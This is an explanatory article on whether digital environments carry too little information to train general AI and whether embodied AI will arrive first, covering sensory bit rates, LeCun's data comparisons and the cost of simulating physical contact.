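# Are digital environments too low-bandwidth to simulate reality, and will embodied AI come first?

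## What is the low-bandwidth objection, and what does it claim?

The low-bandwidth objection is the claim that the settings a computer can offer a learner, such as text, games and simulated rooms, carry too little information to stand in for the physical world. If so, a system that knew only those settings would lack something that people and animals learn by living among solid objects. The objection is part of a decades-old dispute about whether a machine can become intelligent without a body. Large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text and have no bodies, have revived that dispute.

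In January 2026, Ma and Narayanan of the University of Southern California argued in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence doesn't need a body. They dismissed the low-bandwidth objection in one sentence, but conceded in the next that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably arise first from embodiment, because a consistent simulated world is so complex to create. This is a prediction about cost and engineering, so evidence can bear on it in a way that it seldom can on theories of mind.

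### The terms

Embodiment means having a body in the physical world through which a system senses and acts, as a warehouse robot does with its camera and gripper. Virtual embodiment means having a simulated body in a simulated physical world, like a game character that has to learn to walk over simulated ground. *A call for embodied AI* (2024) uses the term more broadly, counting even a network router as embodied if it senses the traffic around it and adapts.

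A digital environment is any non-physical setting that an agent can observe and act in. Examples include the walking character's world, a chessboard in software, a code repository (the files that make up a program) and the web. Bandwidth is how much information an environment or channel delivers to a learner per second; a video of a football match has more bandwidth than a written report of it. An environment is consistent if its rules stay the same and its state persists, so that a cup left on a table is still there when the agent turns back.

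Grounding is the connection between symbols and things outside them that gives the symbols meaning. A child who has touched a hot stove has grounding for the word "hot". Grounding doesn't require physical touch. A coding program has grounding for the word "works" if a test runs its code and reports a crash.

An agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions. A thermostat has a very simple policy of switching the heating on below a set temperature. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, making actions that earn reward more likely. For example, a program can learn Go by playing thousands of games against itself and coming to favour the moves that led to wins.

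### The argument that grounding is enough

Ma and Narayanan argue against both functionalists, who think of intelligence as complex information processing, whatever machinery carries it out, and supporters of embodied cognition, who think the body matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) defines cognition as embodied when it depends deeply on features of an agent's body beyond the brain.

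Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They collected five published definitions of intelligence, including "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and argued that anything with the four properties would satisfy all five. Then they asked what each property requires.

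Motivation requires an agent to rank some states of the world above others. Ma and Narayanan argue that a pure predictor cannot do this because it learns only which symbols tend to go together, which doesn't make any symbol better than another. The ranking has to come from outside the symbols, through grounding. Some biologists and philosophers tie motivation to the survival of a living body. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just an unusually long and difficult goal, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could provide motivation too.

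They argue that prediction does not even require grounding. Language models predict text from its statistics alone, well enough to pass for human in typed conversation.

To understand causes, an agent has to interact with its environment. It acts, observes what changes, and gradually separates the changes it produced from those that would have happened anyway. This requires an environment with stable rules, but Ma and Narayanan see no reason why those must be the rules of physics. To learn from experience, an agent needs a way to value states, which grounding again supplies, and a way to move towards better ones. For moving towards better states, Ma and Narayanan point to reinforcement learning, which has produced superhuman chess and Go players without bodies.

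Much depends on the definition, as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. Taken literally, it is broad enough to include a program that taught itself Go, which has a goal, predicts the effects of its moves, tests them by playing and improves with practice. If that were enough, AI without a body would have arrived years ago, and the order of arrival would already be known. The concession is meaningful only if it concerns general AI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Definitions of general AI differ on whether physical tasks such as plumbing or nursing count, and a person who insists that they do has partly answered the question of order before looking at any evidence.

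### The reply and the concession

Ma and Narayanan reply to the charge that digital environments are too low-bandwidth to simulate reality by calling this "a practical constraint, not a theoretical one". Unlike a theoretical limit, a practical one can be overcome with more money and computing power. An appendix supports the reply with three technical points, which concern what is possible rather than price: digital samples can reproduce continuous signals, human senses have finite resolution, and several kinds of input together carry more information than one.

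The reply also assumes that the body's role in thinking is to send signals to the brain and carry out its commands. If so, another source of the same signals could replace the body, and the only open question is how many resources that would take. But some supporters of embodied cognition hold that the body is part of thinking itself. If they are right, no stream of signals can replace it, whatever the bandwidth. Critics dispute this claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. Ma and Narayanan in effect side with the critics by arguing that what an agent computes does not depend on the hardware that runs it.

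The paper concedes in a single sentence that AI "will likely arise *first* from embodiment". Its reason is that simulation is difficult, so "embodiment" has to mean a physical body here, although elsewhere the paper also uses the word for simulated bodies. It doesn't estimate what an adequate simulated world would cost or compare that with the cost of building and running robots, and it gives no dates.

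A second appendix goes further on physical intuition, the everyday sense of how things fall, slide and break. Ma and Narayanan think a system could learn it from images and sound, but only very inefficiently, and they allow that bodily experience may be the only tractable way. They give no figures for this either. But they also claim that intelligence does not require physical intuition. If it does not, the difficulty of learning it from a screen is no reason to expect embodied AI first, and the prediction needs another premise. The most likely one is their remark about a "sufficiently complex" digital environment, but they do not say how complex it must be.

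### Where the objection comes from

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested two ways machine learning might begin. People could start a machine on an abstract activity such as chess, or they could buy it the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

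Turing also noticed a different bandwidth problem. If a pupil learns only from rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher needs another channel, such as language. He was less concerned about whether the pupil had legs or eyes, because he thought the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

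Ma and Narayanan trace the objection to Hubert Dreyfus and Michael Polanyi. They take from Dreyfus the idea that the world, at a high enough resolution, contains more than symbols can convey. His best-known argument is different. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus borrowed an example from Charles Taylor about betting on horses. A bettor reads in the paper that a jockey's mother died yesterday, knows the jockey is easily upset, and for once bets against what past results suggest. A computer could store that fact, but it would also store the fact that the jockey's second cousin has become a dogcatcher in another city, and it would have to check each such fact for relevance, without end. The bettor doesn't need to search this way because his concern with winning makes the one fact stand out. Dreyfus thought that this sense of what matters comes from having needs and bodily skills.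 He concluded that the possibility of AI "boils down to" the possibility of an artificial embodied agent.

So the machine in Dreyfus's example has too many facts, and a wider channel would only add more. His argument doesn't depend on sampling rates or screen resolutions, but changes in how AI works have weakened it. Dreyfus was criticizing programs that searched through explicit facts according to rules, whereas networks that learn from data don't store what they know as a list to search. He also thought further progress towards a machine that could take dictation was unlikely, and such machines are now common. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had already made fun of him for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

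Polanyi contributed the idea of tacit knowledge, knowledge from physical experience that nobody can put fully into words. Dreyfus illustrates its bodily side with a blind man using a cane, who notices the objects the cane touches and not the changing pressure in his palm. If nobody can write such knowledge down, no amount of reading will supply it. That is a serious problem for a learner that has only text, but a smaller one for a learner with video or a simulator, which doesn't need anyone to put the knowledge into words.

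The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot can look at it again instead of maintaining a description. Brooks also argued from evolution that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reason come fairly easily afterwards. Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. One could equally argue that symbols were the key invention, since progress sped up once they existed. Brooks replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his. Evolutionary time is also a loose guide to engineering difficulty, because engineers need not follow the path evolution took.

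Brooks's robots are odd evidence for the bandwidth objection, because two of them, Tom and Jerry, took in almost nothing of the rich world around them. They were toy cars with four infrared sensors each, and each sensor delivered one bit, indicating whether something was near. With four bits at a time, the cars avoided obstacles, wandered about and followed moving objects. Brooks's group had designed this behaviour by hand and the cars learned nothing, so they are weak evidence about how much information a learner needs. But they do show the difference between how much there is in an environment and how much of it reaches the agent, which the word "bandwidth" tends to blur.

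The modern wording comes from *AI and the limits of language*, a 2022 essay on chatbots by the philosopher Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The essay called language "a very low-bandwidth method for transmitting information" and concluded that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. LeCun has kept to this view, telling an audience in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But his objection is to text, so one can accept it and still think a digital environment could be rich enough. The 2022 essay says that images, recordings and maps easily convey what sentences convey badly, and Ma and Narayanan list LeCun among those who think agents in simulated physics could become intelligent.

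### The concession in four steps

Stated in full, the prediction that embodied AI will come first runs like this:

1. Reality offers a learner more information than any digital environment does.
2. A general AI has to learn from something about as rich as reality.
3. Building a digital environment that rich costs more than giving the learner a physical body.
4. So embodied AI comes first.

Ma and Narayanan do not set out the argument this way, and they might reject some of the wording. But their stated reason supports their prediction only if something like each step is true.

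It is hard to deny that reality contains more than a digital environment, but it is less obvious that a learner can use the extra richness, because eyes and cameras discard most of what is there. The objection depends mainly on the demand that a learning environment be as rich as reality, and this is the step that Ma and Narayanan's own main argument most undermines. A digital environment could fall far short of reality and still be sufficient, just as a flight simulator can train pilots without modelling the passengers' luggage. A cost comparison should include the computing and labour needed to build a simulated world that behaves correctly, as well as the hardware, repairs and hours of practice that a robot needs.

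Even if all of that is true, it does not quite follow that embodied AI will come first. Giving a learner a body may be cheaper than simulating a rich world for it, but AI without a body could still arrive first if companies invest more in software because it earns money sooner. There may also be ways to build AI that need neither a body nor a simulated world.

### Three routes without a physical body

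The most literal way to do without a physical body is virtual embodiment, in which developers build a simulated world, put a simulated body in it and let a policy learn there. Advocates of embodiment also use this approach. *A call for embodied AI* traces the turn to embodiment in the 1980s to the lack of "rich, high-bandwidth interactions" in disembodied agents, and it treats simulators as training grounds for embodied ones. The low-bandwidth objection applies most strongly to virtual embodiment because developers have to put every relevant detail into the simulated world. The policy can't learn what they leave out, and if they get the world's behavior wrong, the policy learns something false about the real world.

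Another route is to learn from recordings of the real world, such as text, photographs and video. Nobody has to program the physics, but the information is limited to what people recorded, which is a severe limit for text. The greater weakness may be that a recording does not respond to the learner. In a 1963 experiment described in *A call for embodied AI*, Held and Hein gave two kittens the same visual input on a carousel, which one kitten controlled while the other only watched. Only the kitten in control developed normal vision. Kittens are not neural networks, but the amount of visual information does not explain this difference. By Ma and Narayanan's standard, recordings alone would also fall short on causal understanding, whatever their bandwidth, because they do not allow interaction.

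An agent can also act in software that is real rather than simulated, such as a code repository. If it changes a file and the program stops running, the feedback comes from a real consequence, so its accuracy doesn't depend on a simulation. Nobody has to build the environment for the agent, because people already made it for their own use. The remaining objection is that an agent could master software and still know little about anything else. Ma and Narayanan picture an intelligence without a body this way, as an agent that earns money online. The only reason they give for expecting embodied AI first is the difficulty of creating a simulated world, and such an agent doesn't need one.

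In practice, developers combine the routes. A language model may learn from an archive of text and then practise on real programming tasks through reinforcement learning. This training doesn't require a simulated kitchen, so the objection applies to such a system only if general AI requires the kind of physical knowledge people gain by working in a real kitchen.

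## How much information does the physical world offer, and how much can a digital channel carry?

A real kitchen contains a vast amount of detail, down to the grain of the worktop and the air currents above the kettle. A cook's eyes, ears and skin pick up a small part of it, and the cook uses a still smaller part when deciding to turn down the heat. People use the same word, "bandwidth", for what the world contains, what the senses deliver and what a learner uses.

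Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The physical world has no obvious bit count, because the number depends on which differences we choose to count, such as the position of a pan, of each crumb, or of each molecule. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) collects estimates for the senses, including a table from the 1980s in which Zimmermann put vision at about 10 million bits a second, touch at one million, hearing and smell at 100,000, and taste at 1,000. He thought that at most about 40 bits a second reached consciousness. Such estimates are accurate to within about a factor of ten.

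A digital environment therefore has to satisfy the learner's senses at most, and perhaps only the part of their input that the learner uses.

### What digital signals can preserve

Ma and Narayanan use the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem to answer the worry that reality is continuous and computers are not. Sampling means measuring a signal at regular intervals. If a signal contains no frequency above some limit and is sampled at more than twice that limit, the samples determine the whole signal, including its values between the samples.

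Human hearing reaches about 20,000 cycles a second (20 kHz), so a recording needs more than 40,000 samples a second. A compact disc has 44,100. Each sample takes 16 bits, enough to distinguish 65,536 levels, and stereo needs two channels:

44,100 samples × 16 bits × 2 channels = 1,411,200 bits a second

An hour of this fills about 635 megabytes, which is a trivial amount of storage today.

The condition about frequency matters because a 30 kHz tone reaching the recorder would produce exactly the same samples as a 14.1 kHz tone, and the disc would then contain a tone that was not in the original sound. Engineers prevent this by filtering out high frequencies before sampling, so they have to decide in advance which frequencies the listener can do without. The theorem also assumes exact measurements, whereas 16-bit samples are slightly rounded. Neither the filtering nor the rounding matters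 much to a human ear. But the theorem covers only one signal, such as the air pressure at one microphone, and a listener who crosses the room hears a different one.

Ma and Narayanan add that a neural network with finitely many neurons can approximate any continuous function as closely as its designer specifies. This result establishes that such a network exists, but not how many neurons a given function needs or whether training will find the right settings.

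They also argue that the senses have limited resolution. This is correct, because noise limits how much information both light-sensitive cells and spiking neurons can carry, but one of their reasons, that a neuron either fires or stays silent, is weak. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, point out that the eye's light-sensitive cells signal with a continuously varying voltage, and that neurons that fire all-or-nothing spikes carry information in the timing of those spikes. They estimate that one cone cell in the eye transmits about 270 bits a second and that a spike carries about two bits.

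But this limit applies to one glance at a time. Human sight is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and a scene feels detailed everywhere because people find detail wherever they look. A digital environment must also supply detail wherever the learner looks, including behind any cupboard door the learner might open, but it never needs to deliver the whole kitchen at once.

Ma and Narayanan also argue that text becomes more informative when combined with images, sound and other inputs. A child who sees a glass fall and hears it break can connect the two, which would be impossible from the sight or the sound alone. The total information still can't exceed the sum of what each channel carries, and it is usually less because the channels overlap.

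A learner also won't necessarily use the information an extra channel delivers. Xie and Alanwar tested robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. When only the instruction identified the task, one policy carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials. When the layout of the scene had been enough to identify the task, they swapped the instruction, and the policy never carried out the new one. A different policy followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time, so how much a policy ignores instructions depends partly on how developers train it.

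### A recording does not answer back

Ma and Narayanan's technical points are about how to deliver a signal. They don't cover the problem that recordings handle poorly, which is what signal to deliver after the learner acts.

According to Brown University's account of his lecture, LeCun defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system imagines taking. If a learner can choose among ten actions at each of six moments, there are a million possible sequences, and a recording preserves only one. An interactive environment has to work out the consequences of whichever sequence the learner picks. The computation needed to simulate physical contact is a separate problem from bandwidth, so a faster cable doesn't reduce it.

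*A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) mathematically separates the two directions of information flow between an agent and its environment. Reactive information flow is how much an agent's past sensations reduce uncertainty about its next action. Active information flow is how much the agent's actions reduce uncertainty about what it will sense next. A film's viewer can't change the next frame, so by this measure the active flow from viewer to film is zero at any resolution.

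### The four-year-old and the library

LeCun has tried to quantify the gap in information between seeing and reading. The data scientist Tho Le recorded one version of LeCun's calculation in notes dated 15 February 2025 (Le, 2025, *Model Distillation*). In it, a large language model trains on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 0.75 words per token and two bytes per word, that comes to 15 trillion bytes, which LeCun rounds to 10<sup>13</sup>.

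The child's side starts with 16,000 waking hours by the age of four:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1 million nerve fibres × 2 eyes × 10 bytes a second ≈ 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

LeCun concluded that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. His figures give a ratio closer to 77, but they are too rough for the difference to matter.

LeCun has since cut his visual data rate to a twentieth and raised his amount of text tenfold, so the child no longer takes in more data than the text contains. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him putting the text at 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and the optic nerve at about one megabyte a second, which over 16,000 hours also makes roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* likewise describes the two amounts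 as about the same. A person would still need about 400,000 years to read the text, compared with 16,000 hours to take in the visual data.

Either version shows that vision supplies raw data much faster than reading, but not that a digital channel is too narrow. One megabyte a second is eight million bits a second, and high-definition video streams at about five million, according to Zimmer (2024) in the *New York Times*. At five million bits a second, 16,000 hours of video would take up about 36 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A model can train on as many bytes of video as the child receives, so the comparison supports only LeCun's objection to text.

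### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister get a far smaller number by measuring what people do with their input. For a given task, they estimate how many different actions a person could have carried out in the time, ignoring variations that don't affect the result. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second.

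To rule out slow fingers as the cause of these low rates, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, in which a player inspects the cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, and the record holder took in one of them in 5.5 seconds, which is just under 12 bits a second. The rate was 18 bits a second for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards and five for memorizing binary digits. Reading reached 28 to 45 and recognizing objects 30 to 50, but nothing in their survey came near the capacity of the eye. The six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and the retina compresses this at least tenfold before it reaches the optic nerve.

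| Channel or activity | Bits a second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerve of one eye | 100 million or less | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerve, LeCun's lower figure | 8 million | Economist Writing Every Day |
| High-definition video stream | 5 million | Zimmer |
| Stereo sound on compact disc | 1.4 million | Calculated above |
| Touch, whole body, 1980s estimate | 1 million | Xie and Alanwar |
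| Speech | 39 | Xie and Alanwar |
| Fast typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |

If LeCun's four-year-old took in ten bits a second for 16,000 hours, the total would be 72 megabytes. Counted the same way, at one bit per character, his 10 trillion tokens of text would still come to more than four terabytes. The text would then hold more than 60,000 times as much information as the child took in, reversing LeCun's estimate that the child took in fifty times as much as the text holds.

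That reversal also calls for caution, because the ten-bit figure covers only deliberate tasks. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that the argument about conscious tasks was "pretty airtight", but that the figure omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that counting those signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

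The brain-implant company Paradromics roughly estimates the missing part. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, recording a person's posture ten times a second takes about 465 bits a second. This probably overstates the new information, since a body's posture is easy to predict from its posture a tenth of a second earlier. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, separated the predictable part from the corrections people make when something surprises them. Those corrections carried more information when the task was harder, which is evidence against a fixed human rate.

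Excluding irrelevant variations from the count also matters more for robots than for typists. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to the count, because the text stays the same. But when a hand holds an egg, the force of the grip determines whether the egg breaks.

### Why raw bits are a poor measure of learning

Suppose one camera films a blank wall for a day while another films television static. The wall footage takes up many gigabytes of raw video, but a learner could get nearly everything from a single frame, because every frame predicts the next. No program can compress the static, so it contains as many bits of information as a video can, but a learner would get nothing from it because no part of it predicts any other part.

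Natural scenes lie between the two, and Zheng and Meister use kittens to show how misleading a raw count can be. In a well-known experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Allowing for head tilts, the edges they saw spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. Even if their brains adapted perfectly to this, they learned only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits, from millions of images. But the calculation covers only one statistic of the scene, so it doesn't limit what a kitten can learn about how objects move or which ledges will hold its weight.

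Text also contains redundancy. A computer usually stores an English letter in eight bits, although the letter carries about one bit of information. A program doesn't have to store what it can predict, so good prediction allows good compression. Xie and Alanwar report that a language model trained mainly on text could compress fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their size, while the standard image format PNG compressed them to 58.5%. These figures leave out the size of the model, but they suggest that some regularities a network learns from text carry over to pictures.

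LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text and considers this an advantage, according to Le's notes. In self-supervised learning, a network predicts hidden parts of its data from the rest, which works only if the parts are related. He is right, but redundancy also weakens his comparison of byte totals. A second hour on the same street adds as many bytes as an hour in an unfamiliar city, but much less to learn. How much a learner gains depends on how much predictable structure it hasn't yet picked up, which a byte total doesn't measure for either the child or the model.

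### Learning through fewer senses

A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that comparisons of people's sensory data with a model's training data should include blind and deafblind people. By Zimmermann's estimates, a person born blind lacks about nine-tenths of the usual sensory input. Language doesn't replace the missing volume of data. Frank (2023) put a soft upper bound of 60 million words on what a child hears by age five, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens.

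People born blind know a great deal about even the visual side of the world, though they should understand the world much less well than sighted people if the amount of data were decisive. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) recounts that blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgments of how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which the two groups largely agreed about the shape, texture and size of animals. The groups differed most on colour, but they had the same understanding of why objects have the colours they do.

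Blind people's knowledge has specific gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reviews work in which blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026), blind and sighted people also agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured objects whose colour serves no purpose. One would expect these gaps if blind people learn about colour mainly from what others find worth mentioning.

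Hands-on experience appears to matter too. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found that blind people produced silent gestures as often as sighted people for objects people can handle, but less often for animals and for objects people can't handle.

Deafblindness is a harder test, but the best-known case is a single person, Helen Keller, whom Turing used as an example. She lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words her teacher spelled into her palm, and later earned a university degree. She was exceptional, and being able to see and hear for her first 19 months may have helped.

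All this is good evidence that a mind can develop on a small fraction of the usual sensory data, but not that it can develop without a body, because blind and deafblind people still move about, handle things and feel the results. They also don't have to work out the visual world alone, since sighted people have already put much of it into words.

### The shortage of touch recordings

Digital records cover touch worse than any other sense, but not because of its data rate. Zimmermann put touch at one million bits a second, less than a stereo compact disc. That figure is decades old, and Xie and Alanwar found no modern estimate for touch as a whole. Recent measurements cover single nerve fibres. Each fibre conveys at most about one bit per contact on the direction of a force or the curve of a surface. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors.

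In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the problem is the lack of a way to capture, store, transmit and replay touch comparable to what exists for speech, images and text. Speech recognition could build on a century of telephone engineering, image recognition on cameras, and language models on writing. People developed telephones, cameras and writing to carry words or pictures to others at a distance, and in the process learned which parts of the signal matter. Brooks therefore expected the robot makers Figure and Tesla to fail in their plans to teach robots manual skills from video of human hands.

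He points to a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long. She still succeeds, using sight and the forces she can feel in the rest of her hand. But she had learned the skill with feeling in her fingertips, so the demonstration can't show how well somebody could have learned it without that feeling.

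Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with makers of humanoids for investors' money. His historical analogy is also weaker for vision than for speech, because the pixels an image network receives are close to what the camera's sensor measured. A network might likewise find its own way to encode touch if it had enough recordings, but somebody would still have to make them.

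Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The wearer puts a hand into a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements while its sensors record contact. Brooks first wrote that the device reproduced these sensations on the wearer's fingertips, but after checking with Agrawal he corrected this to say that the wearer feels only resistance at the joints. The wearer therefore steers the robot hand with much less feeling than usual.

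Better sensors would not fully solve the problem with recordings. How a peach feels depends on how hard and fast a finger presses it, so even a perfect recording of one squeeze doesn't capture how a gentler one would feel.

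## Why is it hard to simulate a consistent and detailed world?

A simulated peach has to respond correctly to any squeeze. Most robot simulators use a physics engine for this, hand-written software that computes how objects move and touch. The engine divides time into short steps and calculates each step from the one before.

A simulation engine stores the position of every object, so it can easily keep objects from disappearing while the robot looks away. A neural network that generates its world as video can fail to do this. It is much harder for the engine to make an object behave like a real one when something touches it.

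### One step of a physics engine

*Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its framework for training simulated robots, describes a loop in which the policy chooses an action, the physics engine runs one or more steps, and the policy then receives new observations. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, simulated a cheap robot arm with 240 physics steps and 30 actions a second, so the engine ran eight steps per action.

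At the start of each step, the engine reads the position and speed of every object and the commands to the robot's motors. Most simulators assume a motor delivers the commanded force at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) points out that real motors lag, gears have play in them, and a draining battery reduces the available force.

Next the engine checks for collisions. To save time, it replaces detailed shapes with simpler ones, so a mug's handle might become a few blocks. It also checks only once per step. At 240 steps a second, an object moving at ten metres a second travels about four centimetres between checks, so it could pass through a thin wall unless the engine has extra safeguards.

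The hardest part is then finding the contact forces. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) explains that a finger either touches an object or doesn't, and can push but not pull, so the equations change form whenever a contact begins or ends. Because of friction, they also change when a contact switches between sticking and slipping. For a rigid rod sliding on rough ground, the equations can have no solution or several.

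The forces also depend on one another, so pressing harder with the thumb changes the load on every other finger. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026), engines such as Bullet work through the contacts one after another, while MuJoCo, a widely used robotics engine, uses Newton's method to improve a guess at the whole solution. Both repeat until the answer is good enough. The remaining error often appears as overlap, such as a fingertip slightly inside the mug.

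The engine uses these forces to update speeds and positions in discrete steps. This only approximates continuous motion, and the errors can accumulate. Rounding adds a little more error. The graphics-processor (GPU) solvers that *Kamino* (2026) compares all use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, while MuJoCo on an ordinary processor defaults to 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen.

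In chaotic systems, such as a break shot in pool, a tiny error soon changes the outcome. Such an error would ruin a prediction of one particular shot, but it matters less for training, because two real break shots also come out differently, and the learner only needs outcomes that could have happened.

Finally, the simulator renders what the robot's sensors would detect. Many simulators assume a perfect camera, without lens flare or distortion from fast movement. They also tend to add the same simple random noise everywhere, although a real depth camera gets less accurate with distance and loses data at the edges of objects.

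### What finer detail costs

Engines often treat a contact as a stiff spring, which pushes back harder the deeper one object sinks into another. A mass on a spring vibrates at a natural frequency ω, which depends on the stiffness k and the mass m. For a 0.1 kg object on a contact of stiffness 100,000 newtons per metre:

ω = √(k/m) = √(100,000 / 0.1) = 1,000 radians a second

A simple explicit method calculates the force at the start of a step and applies it for the whole step. If the step is too long, the contact force keeps acting after it should have stopped, and each bounce is bigger than the last. Common methods of this type need steps shorter than 2/ω, where ω is the contact's natural frequency. Here that limit is two milliseconds. A contact a hundred times stiffer has ten times the natural frequency, so the limit falls to 0.2 milliseconds and one simulated second takes at least 5,000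 steps instead of 500.

In *Alloy*, Gupta and Rohilla (2026) use a rule of the same form to decide how often the parts of their physics engine must exchange forces. Exchanges must be frequent for stiff contacts between light objects but not for soft contacts between heavy ones. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) uses two-millisecond steps to keep simulated muscles and contacts stable, and its policy makes one decision every ten steps.

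Developers can use fewer steps by making contacts softer than they really are. If the contact in the example had a stiffness of only 1,000 newtons per metre, steps of almost 20 milliseconds would be stable. But the object would sink a millimetre into the table under its own weight, and a finger pressing with ten newtons would sink in a centimetre.

Implicit methods, another option, solve for the forces at the end of each step, so they stay stable with longer steps, although each step takes more computation. They can still miss what happens within a step. Half a vibration of the original contact lasts about three milliseconds, so an engine taking ten-millisecond steps can't reproduce how that impact unfolds.

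Finer detail in space takes even more computation. Suppose an engine divides a block of rubber into small cubes. Halving their width gives 2³ = 8 times as many. Each cube then has an eighth of the mass but half the stiffness, so its natural frequency doubles and the longest safe time step halves. With eight times the cubes and twice the steps, the engine does 16 times the work. Explicit fluid simulations have a similar limit on the time step, because nothing should travel much further than one cell in a step.

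Going from one-centimetre cells to one-millimetre cells therefore multiplies the work by 10,000. An engine can use small cells only where they matter, such as next to a knife, but in a simple explicit method the whole scene must still use the short time step that the smallest cells require. In one of Gupta and Rohilla's code examples, 1,536 particles represent about 98 millilitres of water, so each particle stands for a cube four millimetres wide, or roughly one drop. Particles this size may be adequate for simulating a glass being filled, but they can't represent a thin film of oil in a pan.

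These calculations support Ma and Narayanan's view that the limit is practical, since more computing does produce more detail. They also show that the computing required rises quickly as detail increases.

### Why walking is easier to simulate than cooking

Twelve numbers are enough to describe a rigid object's position, orientation and motion. A four-legged robot needs only a few more for each joint. It touches the ground mainly with its feet, and its manufacturer can measure the masses of its parts. Its policy corrects its balance many times a second, so a small error in one footstep need not spoil the next. Aljalbout and colleagues list walking over difficult ground as a success of training in simulation, along with drone racing, where policies trained this way have beaten human champions.

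A towel has no short description, because a physics engine has to track many points on it, and any part can fold over and touch any other. Liquids also split and merge. Cutting an object changes which of its parts are connected, so the engine must keep updating its model during the cut.

Simulators handle these materials with further approximations. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) describes a surgical robotics engine that can model soft tissue as particles that stay at set distances from their neighbours. Suturing needs an extra rule that makes the needle and thread follow a path through the tissue.

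Cooking is even harder to simulate because the material changes. Gupta and Rohilla give each object a card with measured values such as density, stiffness and friction, but no single set of values fits an egg that goes into the pan liquid and comes out solid. A simulator would have to model heat, moisture and chemistry, or a designer would have to script the change. A scripted egg can set after three minutes, but it won't burn in an overheated pan unless the designer scripted that too.

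In August 2026, *GAUGE*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues, compared three physics engines with reality. The researchers filmed real objects with a motion-capture system accurate to about a millimetre, measured the objects' physical properties, and rebuilt 14 types of experiment in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. The experiments included a bouncing ball, cloth flung through the air and foam under compression. No engine was accurate throughout, and the largest errors came in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of solid foam.

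Even rigid objects are easy to simulate only when they don't collide hard, as the errors in sudden impacts show. Wang and colleagues left every setting except the measured properties at its default, so an expert could probably have got better results from each engine. They did not test fluids.

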